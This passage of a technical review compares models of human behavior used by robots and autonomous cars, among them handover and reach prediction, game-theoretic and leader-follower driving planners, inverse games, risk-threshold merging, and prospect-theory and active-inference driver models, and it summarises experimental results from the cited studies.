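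Liu and colleagues suggest that the perfect-partner assumption did little harm because the robot corrected for it quickly. They compare this to model predictive control of a machine, where replanning makes up for a rough model. Each new plan is also the best one still available to the pair, whatever the person has done so far.

But replanning can't recover lost time, and it doesn't change the robot's model of the person. If someone keeps going to the nearest target when they should head for a shared one, then each time the robot replans, it will still predict that they will go to the shared one. A robot that modeled this habit could complete the nearby target itself to remove the distraction.

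Replanning is also less useful in a handover. Once the person has taken the mug by the handle, the robot has let go and can't do much about the shelf. In a route-planning puzzle, the robot has several chances to adjust, so it can manage with a worse model of its partner.

### Predicting a reach

Robots that share a workbench with people also need to predict movements that last about a second. For *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016) recorded ten pairs of people standing side by side and placing colored balls on pegs. Each person followed a fixed order, so the researchers could study how people moved without having to predict which peg they would choose.

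They assumed that each reach minimizes a weighted sum of features, at least compared with similar reaches. Some features measure smoothness, such as squared acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Others measure how far the arm is from a resting posture, and sixteen measure distances between parts of the two people's bodies. To learn the weights, the method generates many smooth variations on each recorded reach and looks for weights that make the recorded one probable by comparison:

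P(recorded reach) = exp(−w · Φ) / Σ exp(−w · Φ′)

Here w lists the weights, Φ contains the features of the recorded reach, and Φ′ contains the features of each variation. This method estimates the sum over alternatives from samples, whereas Levine and Koltun's method replaces it with a formula.

A typical plan has 100 points over about one second and extends all the way to the peg. The researchers also trained on shorter segments of the recorded reaches, made by moving the starting point forward 0.1 seconds at a time, so that the learned cost would suit a planner that replans partway through a reach. Like the grasp model, this one covers only the current action, so nothing that happens after the hand arrives affects the predicted path.

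The learned weights were largest for acceleration and jerk, while the distance between the two people's wrists had no influence. Mainprice and colleagues measured error by aligning the predicted and recorded movements to allow for differences in speed, then adding the distances between them. Lower scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Error measured at | With replanning | Without replanning |
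|---|---|---|---|
| Seven reaches to the same area | Hand | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| Seven reaches to the same area | Joints | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Twenty reaches by several people | Hand | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Twenty reaches by several people | Joints | 46.4 | 46.0 |
| One reach with the partner in the way | Hand | 44.9 | 52.8 |
| One reach with the partner in the way | Joints | 36.2 | 49.2 |

Mainprice and colleagues concluded that replanning is generally unnecessary for reaches like the first 27. It clearly helped only when the partner got in the way, in a single reach that the researchers picked to show the benefit. There it cut the error by 15% at the hand and 26% at the joints. The replanning version received the partner's recorded position at each new step, while the other version had only the partner's starting position and predicted a path straight through the partner's arm. Both versions planned all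 the way to the peg, so the improvement came from newer information about the partner.

On the twenty reaches, the learned cost did only slightly better at the hand than a simple cost that penalized acceleration alone, and it did worse at the joints. When both used replanning, the joint error was 46.4 for the learned cost and 40.3 for the simple one.

In a further test, fifteen people did the same task beside a robot that moved through a preset sequence. The learned cost function, used without replanning, predicted their movements better than two hand-tuned cost functions in every run. Errors were largest in the first run, when people hesitated, and fell as people got used to the robot. The model assumes the person always moves toward the goal, so it cannot represent someone who stops to see what the robot will do.

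### If the partner looks ahead

In the mug example, the robot does worse by overestimating the person's foresight than by underestimating it. Planning for a person who looks ahead when the person is actually shortsighted raises the total cost from 5 to 9, while the opposite mistake raises it from 4 to 5.

The first of these losses won't always be larger, but a robot that plans for a shortsighted partner is guaranteed a result no worse than it predicted if the partner turns out to look ahead. However the robot holds the mug, a person who minimizes the total cost will do at least as well as one who minimizes only the cost at the handover. A robot that plans for a farsighted partner can get a worse result than it predicted if the partner turns out to be shortsighted. The guarantee holds only if the robot and the person share a reward that the robot knows, so it doesn't carry over to driving.

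It also fails if the robot is wrong about what the person will do next. If the robot turns the mug's handle away to help with the shelf, but the person is planning to drink from it, they have to take it awkwardly or turn it around. Cini (2019) found that people handing things over tend to hold the working end and leave the handle free, which would let the receiver use the object comfortably. This suggests that givers allow for the receiver's next task, but it doesn't show whether receivers plan for that task themselves.

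The robot could instead rely on what the person tells it. *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025) describes a robot that uses spoken and unspoken commands to work out which object someone wants, and considers the person's explicit and implicit preferences when deciding how to grip it. An explicit preference could reveal a plan that the robot would miss if it considered only comfort.

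A robot that learns while it works can also mistake a person's planning for a comfort preference. Someone may take the mug by its body, the less comfortable grasp, to make the shelf easier to reach. Bestick and colleagues' formula treats that choice as evidence that the person finds the handle uncomfortable. The robot may then keep turning the handle away, even when there is no shelf to reach.

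## The case for longer horizons and for treating driving as a game

Unlike a robot and the person it hands a mug to, two drivers may want different things, and each can try to change what the other does. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, opens with a driver who is about to pass a truck when another driver comes up fast from behind, hoping to squeeze through and cut in. The first driver could brake and let the other in safely, or accelerate and perhaps close the gap soon enough to make the other give up.

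The follower in Sadigh's model would never accelerate to change the other car's plan, because a follower takes that plan as fixed. Fisac and colleagues point out that this assumption merely reverses the roles in older planners, where the car took the driver's path as fixed. They also object that drivers can't realistically know the car's plan except over very short windows. They argue that a car that counts on people to make way can drive too aggressively.

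Their own model assumes that drivers think roughly about how they will affect each other over the next few seconds, without working out the vehicles' exact motion. They argue that this assumption is reasonable but don't measure how far ahead drivers look.

### Why a follower gives way too easily

A made-up merge shows where the two views differ. An automated car is trying to move left into a small gap, and first chooses whether to nudge toward the line. If it does, the driver in the left lane either eases off, losing 1 point, or holds their speed, losing nothing. The car then merges or backs off. It gains 10 points for merging into an open gap and loses 5 for backing off after a nudge. If it merges when the driver has held their speed, they crash and each loses 100. If the car never nudges, it gets 0.

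Under the follower model, the driver treats the car's planned moves as fixed. If the car plans to nudge and then merge, holding speed would cause a crash, so the driver slows down and the car gets its reward of 10.

In the game, the car's last move depends on what the driver has done, so solving it starts from the end. If the driver has held their speed, the car does better to back off and lose 5 than to continue and lose 100. The car would therefore not carry out the threat that made the follower give way. The driver can work this out too, and sees that they lose nothing by holding speed and 1 by easing off. With noisy rationality, the driver holds their speed 73% of the time. A nudge is then worth 0.27 × 10 − 0.73 × 5, or about −1, so the car stays in its lane.

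The example uses a single plan that lasts several seconds, and the follower model is weakest over periods that long. Within half a second, neither side has time to test whether the other will back down, and Fisac and colleagues accept a simple model of the driver for windows that short.

### A 5-second game inside a half-second planner

Fisac and colleagues use a simplified game to plan over the long horizon and a detailed planner for the short horizon. Solving the game in full detail would be ideal, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and it takes eight to describe the positions, headings and speeds of two vehicles.

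The game lasts 5 seconds, divided into 10 steps of 0.5 seconds. Its state is only three numbers: the distance between the vehicles along the road, the difference in their speeds, and the car's sideways position. A richer version adds the driver's sideways position, so the driver can also change lanes. The grid over these quantities has 73,831 points in the three-number version.

They then work backward from the end of the 5 seconds. At the last step, for every grid point and every action the car might take, they score each of the driver's possible replies by the reward the driver can expect from then on. They turn these scores into probabilities using noisy rationality. They then score each of the car's actions by the car's average reward over those replies, and the best action sets the value of the grid point. One step earlier, an action's score is its immediate reward plus the value of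 the point it leads to. After ten rounds, the grid contains the value, to the car and to the driver, of being in each position with 5 seconds to go.

This is also a leader-follower model, because the driver still sees the car's move before responding, but the car commits to each move for only half a second. The driver can therefore take into account how the car will react next, like the driver who held their speed in the example.

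The detailed planner chooses the actual steering and acceleration. It looks 5 steps of 0.1 seconds ahead (0.5 seconds) and maximizes

(total reward over the 0.5 seconds) + V

where V is the car's value in the game at the position where the window ends. The car looks up this terminal value in the stored grid.

#### Merging and overtaking in simulation

Fisac and colleagues compared this combination with the half-second planner alone on a simulated two-lane highway. The car's reward favored driving in the left lane, going slightly faster than the other driver, and being in front. When the car started in the right lane ahead of the other driver, both planners merged left, but the half-second planner did so slowly. When the car started in the right lane behind the other driver, both planners overtook, but only the combined planner then merged. When the car started behind the other driver in the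 same lane, the half-second planner accelerated, then braked and stayed behind.

In that last case, the combined planner moved right, overtook at up to 39.94 m/s (almost 5 m/s above its target speed) and moved back. If the game allowed the driver to change lanes, the car first drove up close behind to press the driver into moving over, and overtook on the right only if that failed. Modeling drivers as players in a game evidently doesn't make a car drive courteously. Fisac and colleagues say that how courteously it drives depends on the reward its designers choose.

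The car's behavior also depended on how rational it assumed the driver was. It overtook when the rationality parameter was 1 but stayed behind when the parameter was below 0.3, because a less predictable driver made a collision more likely.

Fisac and colleagues tested whether a longer horizon would fix the short planner. They extended it to 20 steps (2 seconds) and started its search from several different maneuvers, but the car still failed to overtake. When the driver ahead kept to a steady 24 m/s, the car had to brake abruptly, because at every step the planner predicted that the driver would speed up out of its way. They attribute the failure to the planner's mistaken assumption that the driver knows the car's plan seconds in advance.

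The abrupt braking supports that conclusion, but the failure to overtake is weaker evidence. Two seconds is much shorter than five, so the planner may have stayed back for the same reason as the driver behind the truck. A follower model that looks 5 seconds ahead would be a more informative comparison, but Fisac and colleagues couldn't extend the window beyond 2 seconds.

These comparisons mostly left out the response term in Sadigh's gradient, which represents how the driver will adjust to a change in the car's plan. When the researchers put the term back into the combined planner, the car in the harder merge tried to move over before it had passed the driver, and the two cars collided. In some other situations, the term made no difference.

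The driver in all these tests was simulated by a simple trajectory optimizer that correctly predicted the car's path for the next 0.5 seconds. The results show that a car can plan better by modeling the interaction as a 5-second game, but they can't show that people reason over 5 seconds, since no people took part.

### Inferring several drivers' rewards at once

Modeling driving as a game requires a reward function for every driver. In an inverse game, an observer looks for reward functions under which the recorded behavior is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no driver could have done better by changing only their own plan.

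Suppose one driver prefers 30 m/s, the driver ahead prefers 24 m/s, and both dislike a difference in speed. Their rewards are −(a − 30)² − p(a − b)² and −(b − 24)² − q(a − b)², where a and b are their speeds and p and q are unknown weights. An observer sees them settle at 28 and 25 m/s. At an equilibrium, the slope of each driver's reward with respect to their own speed is zero, which gives

30 − a = p(a − b) and b − 24 = q(a − b).

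So p is 2/3 and q is 1/3, and the faster driver cares twice as much about matching speeds. If the observer didn't know the preferred speeds, this one observation wouldn't be enough, because a driver who prefers 31 m/s, with a weight of 1, would also settle at 28 m/s.

Each equation contains only one driver's weight, so with perfect measurements the observer could solve for each driver's weight separately. Real sensors are noisy, and some don't measure speed. Earlier methods first estimated the trajectory and then looked for the rewards that best satisfied the equilibrium conditions along it. In *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021) estimate both together. Their method requires the trajectory to satisfy every driver's conditions exactly, and picks the rewards and trajectory that make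 the noisy measurements most probable.

They tested it on simulated traffic, with two vehicles crossing paths and with five cars on a highway. Each estimate used 25 seconds of a single interaction, the same length as the drivers' planning horizon. Both approaches recovered the true weights in the two-vehicle case without noise, but the older one got worse quickly when noise was added. In 104 of its 880 estimates, the inferred rewards were so far off that the researchers could no longer solve the game, and this rose to 218 when the sensors didn't record speed. The new method had no such failures.

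The data came from the same kind of game, so this tests the method when its assumptions hold. One assumption is that each driver chooses a whole plan at the start and takes the others' plans as fixed. Fisac and colleagues solve a stronger kind of game, in which every move depends on the current situation. Peters and colleagues leave this stronger kind, known as a feedback equilibrium, to future work.

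#### Learning during the encounter

A car in traffic can't wait 25 seconds to find out what the other drivers want. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters and Rubies-Royo, 2023) presents a later version of the method that can learn rewards and predict movements at the same time, in a moving window. *LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) had already described a planner that does this by trial and error.

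Their car estimates three numbers for each driver: desired speed, desired lane, and a weight on keeping away from other vehicles, which they call aggressiveness. It keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over these numbers and draws a small set of guesses from it. For each guess, it solves the game and predicts where every vehicle will be at the next time step. When new measurements arrive, the distribution shifts toward the guesses that predicted them best. The car then plans with its best estimate, carries out one step and starts again. With two other drivers, there are six unknown numbers, so each update requires 13 guesses and 13 sets of games.

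The predictions reach 3 seconds ahead. Over 12 seconds of simulated driving, the error in the estimates fell by a factor of 100 for speed and 20 for lane, but only 2 for aggressiveness. The car's error in predicting the other vehicles' paths began at around 4 meters, but within about a second it was close to that of a car that knew everyone's true goals. Assuming that everyone would drive straight at a constant speed worked nearly as well during overtaking, but produced about twice the error when the cars had to steer around an obstacle.

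Le Cleac'h and colleagues also made the car account for its uncertainty about other drivers. When it was unclear whether a driver would cut in or yield, the car slowed down to be safe in either case, then sped up again once the driver's behavior made clear which they would do.

The drivers in these simulations also solved the game, either knowing everyone's goals or using noisy estimates of them. Le Cleac'h and colleagues explain that otherwise the car would have to estimate the other drivers' estimates. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) notes that this method, too, avoids the harder feedback equilibrium.

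Inverse games also need a lot of data if the observer starts with little idea of the answer. In a simulated three-vehicle intersection from *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025), cutting the demonstrations from 100 to 20 raised the average error in the reconstructed trajectories from 0.10 to 0.47.

### How much drivers care about each other

Drivers sometimes slow down to let someone in even though it gains them nothing. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, explain this with social value orientation, a measure that psychologists use for how people divide rewards between themselves and others. They write it as an angle φ in the driver's reward:

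total reward = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other driver's reward)

At φ = 0° the driver is egoistic and ignores the other driver's reward. At 45° both rewards count equally, at 90° only the other's counts, and at −45° the driver is competitive and gains from the other's loss. If slowing down lowers a driver's reward by 1 and raises the merging driver's by 3, the driver slows down when 3 sin φ is greater than cos φ, which holds from about 18° to 90°.

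Schwarting and colleagues considered and rejected a leader-follower model. At a four-way stop, the order of arrival decides who leads, but in most traffic it isn't clear who leads. They use a Nash equilibrium instead and learn the underlying rewards from recordings of a California highway. During an encounter, the car predicts the other driver's path for different values of φ, picks the value whose prediction fits best, and uses it to predict and plan the next N steps. It then acts and updates the estimate.

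The predictions were tested on 92 recorded merges against a baseline model in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Model | Squared error in position, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.000 |
| Game, all drivers egoistic | 0.947 |
| Game, best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Game, angle estimated as the drivers interact | 0.753 |

The game alone reduced the error by only about 5%, and most of the 25% reduction came from the angle. These are squared errors, so the 25% reduction corresponds to a reduction of about 13% in distance.

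In one merge, the driver in the target lane first appeared egoistic and kept the gap closed. About three seconds later the estimate became more prosocial as the driver dropped back, and after the merge it returned to egoistic. It seems unlikely that a person's concern for others would change twice within a few seconds. The estimated angle may also reflect what the rest of the model omits or gets wrong, including the horizon. An egoistic driver who looks far enough ahead may drop back early to avoid braking hard later, and a model with a short horizon could easily misclassify this as prosocial.

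### A game fitted to real intersections

*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of a driving game so far. It uses recordings of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. Each vehicle has ten settings of its own, such as its desired speed, the weight on keeping a gap, and a delay in perceiving other vehicles. The researchers fit these settings by repeated simulation rather than by inverting the equilibrium conditions. They propose settings, solve the whole game, measure how far the simulated vehicles are from the recorded ones, and use the result to choose the next settings. The recorded encounters last a median of 7.9 seconds, or 79 steps of 0.1 seconds.

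The fitted game reproduced the vehicles' positions with an average error of 1.00 meter. That figure makes the model look more accurate than it is, because the fitting used each vehicle's own path, including where and when it ended up. Khakpour and colleagues also tested the game on 96 held-out vehicles, using only their starting positions and speeds, their routes, and average settings for similar drivers. The error rose to 7.42 meters over windows averaging 8.4 seconds. About 90% of the squared error lay along the path, so the errors were mostly in timing, partly because the recordings don't include the traffic lights.

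To isolate the effect of modeling driving as a game, they built two variants with the same costs and fitted them the same way. In the independent variant, each driver reacts to the others but assumes that they won't react. In the cooperative variant, all drivers minimize their total cost. The comparison also included SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with hand-written rules, and a model with rewards learned by IRL. The errors below come from predicting each of the 819 vehicles with settings fitted to other vehicles.

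| Model | All vehicles (m) | Another vehicle close by (m) | No vehicle close by (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| Learned by IRL | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

The game's advantage over the independent variant is 0.47 meters when there is another vehicle to anticipate and only 0.07 meters when there isn't, as we would expect if drivers anticipate each other. The advantage is small, at about 6% of the error. When the models knew where each vehicle would end up, the differences in position error were no longer significant.

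All three variants use the same horizon, so comparing them can't show whether drivers have long horizons. Khakpour and colleagues also didn't test a follower model or a half-second planner. Their results favor models in which drivers expect others to react over ones in which they don't, but don't settle the dispute between Sadigh and Fisac.

#### Weights that ordinary traffic doesn't reveal

Drivers mostly avoid close calls, which makes it hard to learn how they would behave in one. At the intersections, crossing vehicles typically stayed 9 to 13 meters apart, while the game's penalty for a predicted conflict takes effect at around 3 meters. For 71% of the vehicles tested, changing the weight on this penalty made no real difference to how well the game fitted the recording.

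The weight strongly affects how often close encounters end in a collision. Khakpour and colleagues simulated 93 tight encounters in which both vehicles planned 50 steps (5 seconds) ahead and replanned every 0.5 seconds. Raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 reduced the share of encounters that ended in a collision from 43% to 12%. They therefore recommend setting the weight to meet safety targets rather than estimating it from traffic.

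Le Cleac'h and colleagues had the same difficulty with aggressiveness, which their car can't estimate while the vehicles are far apart. They argue that this is harmless because aggressiveness affects predictions only once the vehicles are close enough for the car to estimate it. That works for a car that keeps learning, but it is less reassuring if the car needs the right value during the first close encounter.

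### What the games cost

Fisac and colleagues computed their 5-second game in advance for a straight highway with two vehicles. A car on real roads would need stored values for many situations, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. *LUCIDGames* looks for a single equilibrium path instead of computing values over a grid. On a 16-core processor, it updates 132 times a second with two vehicles, 38 with three and 11 with four. Khakpour and colleagues' more detailed game takes 1.9 seconds to solve for two vehicles and 10.4 seconds for four, which is fast enough for a traffic simulator but too slow for a car that replans every tenth of a second.

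A game can also have more than one equilibrium. If two cars reach a crossing together, it is an equilibrium for either one to go first while the other waits, because each driver is doing the best they can given the other's plan. The rewards alone therefore don't determine who goes first. In Khakpour and colleagues' method, the equilibrium found depends partly on the solver's starting guess. This is a minor problem when inferring rewards, because the recording shows who went first. It is serious for a car that has to predict the other driver, because both will go if each expects the other to wait.

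Dragan's objection that games are a poor model of everyday decisions applies here too. Khakpour and colleagues avoid it by treating the equilibrium as a way to compute how conflicts end, "not as a claim that drivers solve games". Computing how conflicts end is enough for a simulator, but if drivers plan in some other way, the fitted weights may not reflect what they care about.

### Switching between cheap and rich models

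A car doesn't need an elaborate model of every driver at every moment. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simulated car three models of a human driver and lets it choose among them as it drives. In the simplest, the driver keeps a constant velocity. In the next, the driver plans for their own reward and assumes that the car will keep a constant velocity. The richest is Sadigh's follower. Planning takes about twice as long with the second model as with the first, and about four times as long with the follower. All three use a 5-step horizon.

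The car switches when

(estimated gain in reward) − λ × (extra computing time)

is positive, where λ sets how much the designers care about computation. Working out the gain exactly would mean planning with the richer model, which would defeat the purpose. Instead, the car starts from its current plan and estimates how its next action would change if it had a better prediction of the driver. As a stand-in for that better prediction, it uses what the driver has just done. If the gain is large enough, the car goes straight to the richest model, since there may be no time to climb one step at a time. It comes back down one model at a time.

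Sripathy and colleagues tried this in three simulated situations, with 30 different starting positions in each. In one, the car had to merge into a gap that was too small unless the driver behind yielded. Only the follower model predicted that the driver would yield, so the car switched to it for the merge and then back to one that needed less computation. It earned nearly as much reward as a car that used the follower model throughout, with much less computation.

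The method worked less well when the car had to make room for someone else to merge. The reward came only after the other driver had moved over, but the switching rule uses only the next step's reward. With a larger λ, the car switched late and lost much of the benefit. Sripathy and colleagues had to choose λ separately for each situation, and they suggest replacing the one-step reward with a learned estimate of long-term value. They also propose adding more complex game models to the set, but a one-step rule would tend to undervalue a model whose advantage appears only seconds later.

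## The case that drivers are not reward planners of this kind

The follower model and the games differ in how far ahead drivers look and how deeply they reason about each other. But in both, drivers know every vehicle's position and speed, and they choose whatever scores highest. According to the limited-perceiver view, these shared assumptions are wrong.

When a car 100 meters ahead starts to slow down, a planner uses the car's new speed at its next step, but the driver behind may not be able to see that the gap is closing. The driver has to notice the car's image growing, which psychologists call looming. For a car of width w at distance d, with a closing speed of v, the image widens by about wv/d² radians per second. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) uses a detection threshold of 0.00215 radians per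 second. With that threshold and a car 1.72 meters wide, a driver can detect a closing speed as low as 0.5 m/s at 20 meters, but at 100 meters the closing speed must reach 12.5 m/s (45 km/h).

A longer horizon doesn't correct this. A model that plans from a speed the driver can't perceive makes the same mistake whether it looks half a second or 5 seconds ahead. The longer horizon may even make the model less accurate, because planning further ahead can lead it to brake sooner.

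Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, add two objections to modeling driving as a game. The first is that people don't reliably maximize a payoff, even in simple economic experiments. The second is that drivers communicate, through their movements as well as with horns and lights. This second objection applies more to most driving games than to game theory itself, which has long studied signals. The team also had a practical reason to want a different model. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021), they found that a replica of Sadigh's driver model predicted the right maneuver only 40% of the time on recorded highway traffic.

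### Acting only when the risk is too high

Their alternative starts from Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for a solution that is good enough. A driver keeps to a plan as long as it seems safe enough and looks for a new one only when it doesn't. In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour from input signals* (2023), Siebinga and colleagues used this idea to model a merging experiment.

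Nine pairs of people drove simulated vehicles toward a point where two roads merged. The drivers in each pair sat in the same room, separated by a curtain and wearing headphones, and saw the road from above on a screen. They could accelerate and brake but not steer. Both vehicles first traveled through a tunnel at a fixed speed of about 10 m/s, so that each driver could see how fast the other was going. The drivers took control 50 meters (about 5 seconds) before the merge point. If neither changed speed, they would collide. Neither had the right of way, and the researchers told both drivers to keep to their initial speed but avoid a crash. The researchers varied which vehicle was ahead and which was faster, and recorded 990 trials.

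Each modeled driver has a plan, which is a constant acceleration over the next 6 seconds (120 steps of 0.05 seconds). The driver picks the acceleration that minimizes

the sum over all steps of (speed − preferred speed)² + acceleration²

This cost has no term for collisions. Left alone, the driver would simply hold their preferred speed.

The driver also has a belief about where the other vehicle will be at each quarter of a second over the same 6 seconds. The belief comes from the other vehicle's movements, which is the sense in which the model includes communication. The driver sees the other vehicle's position and acceleration accurately but its speed only roughly. They expect it to keep accelerating or braking as it has on average over the last 4 seconds, with an uncertainty of

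σ² = (1/3)² + (variance of its recent accelerations)

in units of m/s². If the other driver has been steady, σ is 0.33. If they have switched back and forth between speeding up and slowing down at 1 m/s², it is 1.05, so erratic driving makes the belief about three times as uncertain. A second, wider distribution allows for surprises such as emergency braking.

Perceived risk is the probability, under this belief, that the two vehicles will be in the same place. Each driver has an upper and a lower risk threshold. When the risk passes the upper threshold, the driver looks for an acceleration that brings the risk well below the lower threshold. When the risk has stayed below the lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver returns to their preferred speed. The thresholds shift slightly with position and speed, so that the driver who is behind has more reason to act.

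In one pair, the left driver's upper threshold was 0.49 and the right driver's was 0.63. If they approach side by side and the risk climbs past 0.5 for both, the left driver acts and the right driver carries on. The left driver's change of speed lowers the risk for both, so the right driver may never have to act. The real pair behaved like this in most trials, with the left driver making nearly all the adjustments. The follower model assigns the yielding role to the human in advance, whereas here it falls to whichever driver tolerates less risk.

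#### How well it matches the drivers

The modeled drivers collided in 29 of 990 trials and the real ones in 28. The average gap at the merge point was 4.8 meters in the model and 4.5 meters in the experiment. In both, drivers who would have reached the merge point ahead were more likely to go first, and drivers with a speed advantage were less likely to. Speed had a smaller effect in the model.

Siebinga and colleagues estimated each person's thresholds only from how much their speed had changed one second after the tunnel. The model therefore produces the gaps and the order of merging without having been fitted to them. But the researchers tuned other settings by hand to match the same experiment, including the 1.6-second delay and the amount of noise, and they didn't test the model on new drivers.

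People held their acceleration steady and changed it at distinct moments, which gave their speed traces a triangular shape. The model does the same, but this is less impressive than it looks because its plans consist of a constant acceleration. Its rule for when to replan is more interesting, because a planner that re-optimizes every tenth of a second would tend to make continual small corrections.

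The model predicted the size of the gap poorly for individual pairs and conditions. In a few trials, both simulated vehicles braked and one came to a complete stop, which no human driver did. Siebinga and colleagues also compared the model only with people, not with a game-theoretic or follower model fitted to the same trials. The results show that beliefs and risk thresholds can produce much of this behavior, but they don't rule out that a reward planner could produce it too.

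The researchers chose the 6-second horizon to suit the scenario and the available computing time, and report that the model is robust to changes in it. The earlier version looked 4 seconds ahead (80 steps) and also behaved plausibly, although they hadn't compared it with human data. A simulated car following another kept a humanlike gap even though its plan didn't specify one.

### Deciding takes time

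A driver waiting to turn across traffic has to decide whether the next gap is long enough. The simplest models of gap acceptance give each driver a minimum gap and assume the driver accepts any longer gap. These models predict whether the driver goes, but not how long the driver hesitates.

In an evidence-accumulation model, the driver adds up evidence over time that it is safe to go, and goes when the total reaches a threshold. As a made-up example, suppose the driver's minimum time gap is 5 seconds and the threshold is 1. At each moment, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the number of seconds left before the oncoming car arrives, minus 5.

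| Gap when the driver first looks | What the driver does |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | Goes after 0.6 seconds |
| 6.5 seconds | Goes after 1 second |
| 6 seconds | Waits |

The 6-second gap is longer than the minimum, but it shrinks while the driver decides, and the evidence never gets past 0.5. In a minimum-gap model, the driver would take all three gaps immediately, as would a planner that knew the oncoming car's speed and needed 5 seconds. With noise in the evidence, the same driver would sometimes take the 6-second gap and sometimes turn down the 6.5-second one. This noise acts while the driver is deciding, so it affects the timing as well as the choice. The noisy rationality used in the planners described earlier makes choices random but does not delay them.

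In *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration of computational psychological theory* (2023), Markkula, Lin and colleagues examined which of these mechanisms a model needs. As Siebinga and colleagues summarize the result, a game in which road users optimize a short-term payoff couldn't explain how drivers and pedestrians interact, and reproducing real behavior required further mechanisms, including implicit communication and theory of mind (representing what the other person wants).

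The failure of a short-term payoff is evidence that a short-horizon planner is not enough on its own, but a longer-term payoff may still be one of the needed mechanisms. The result also divides the critics of reward planning. The drivers in Siebinga and colleagues' model have no theory of mind. They register that the other vehicle is going faster but don't consider whether its driver is in a hurry. That may be enough to model two people merging in a simulator, but not a pedestrian judging whether a driver means to stop.

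### Keeping the reward but distorting the odds

It is also possible to keep the maximizing and change what people maximize. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, a team that includes Sadigh, did this with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioral economics. People in this model overweight small probabilities, underweight large ones, and usually mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. For losses, a probability p counts as

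w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

where δ is between 0 and 1, and a loss of x feels like λx^β, where λ and β are further settings.

Their driving task is a survey question about a driver who is returning a rental car and approaches a yellow light. Running a red light brings a $500 ticket, while stopping makes the driver late and brings a smaller fine. With a made-up late fine of $40 and a 5% chance that the light turns red, the expected cost of accelerating is $25, so a rational driver accelerates. With δ = 0.7, the driver treats the 5% chance as about 11%. The expected ticket then seems to be about $55, which is more than the late fine, so the driver stops.

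Noisy rationality can't produce this preference. However much noise the model assumes, the option with the higher expected reward remains at least as likely as the other. For a driver who prefers the worse option, the closest the model can get is to predict that both are equally likely.

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online whether they would stop or accelerate at a light that might turn red. They varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%), the time allowed (8 seconds or unlimited), and the information given. People were told only that the light might turn red, told the exact probability, or told what had happened to earlier drivers (for example, that the light had turned red for 19 of 380 cars). In every condition, more people chose to stop than to accelerate, even at 5%, where accelerating had the higher expected reward. When the researchers made one option clearly better, people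 chose it 93% of the time.

The prospect-theory model matched people's choices more closely than the noisy-rationality model did. The logarithm of a standard measure of mismatch, where lower is better, was −5.7 for prospect theory and −3.3 for noisy rationality. The whole advantage came from the 5% condition. In the 95% condition, where stopping was the better choice anyway, the two models did equally well.

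The good fit is weak evidence for prospect theory in particular. People had only two options, so each condition yields one number, the share who stopped. The prospect-theory model has six adjustable settings to match that number, while noisy rationality has one. Kwon and colleagues warn that the extra settings could lead to overfitting. The failure of noisy rationality is more informative, because no value of its one setting would have fit the choices.

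They also tested whether the better model helps a robot. Ten people stacked cups with a robot arm and could build a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 that fell 80% of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, which made it the "rational" choice by one point, but people built the stable tower in 75% of trials. A robot that predicted they would build the unstable tower kept reaching for the cup they wanted, while one that used prospect theory helped them finish faster.

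Both tasks involve a single decision, so the horizon is one step with no fixed length in seconds. Kwon and colleagues list this as a limitation, but they also tested longer sequences of choices on a grid, and the prospect-theory model again predicted people better.

### Planning toward preferred observations

Active inference is a theory from computational neuroscience in which people act to bring about the observations they expect and prefer. Drivers in these models still plan over a moving window, but they score plans by expected free energy, where lower is better:

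expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value)

Pragmatic value is high when a plan leads to observations the driver prefers, such as an empty lane ahead and a speed near the limit. Epistemic value is high when the plan is likely to change what the driver believes. Before overtaking, for example, a driver may not know whether there is a car in the next lane. A glance in the mirror has epistemic value because it lets the driver find out, even though it doesn't move the car forward.

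Sadigh's probing car needed a hand-tuned weight to balance information against progress. Active inference measures both in the same units, so it needs no such weight. But the modeler still has to decide how strongly the driver prefers each observation, which affects the balance in much the same way.

In *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to driving past an object that might hide a pedestrian and to texting at the wheel. The simulated driver looks 4 seconds ahead, in 20 steps of 0.2 seconds. Schumann and colleagues later adopted this step length from the model.

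#### Reproducing crashes as well as escapes

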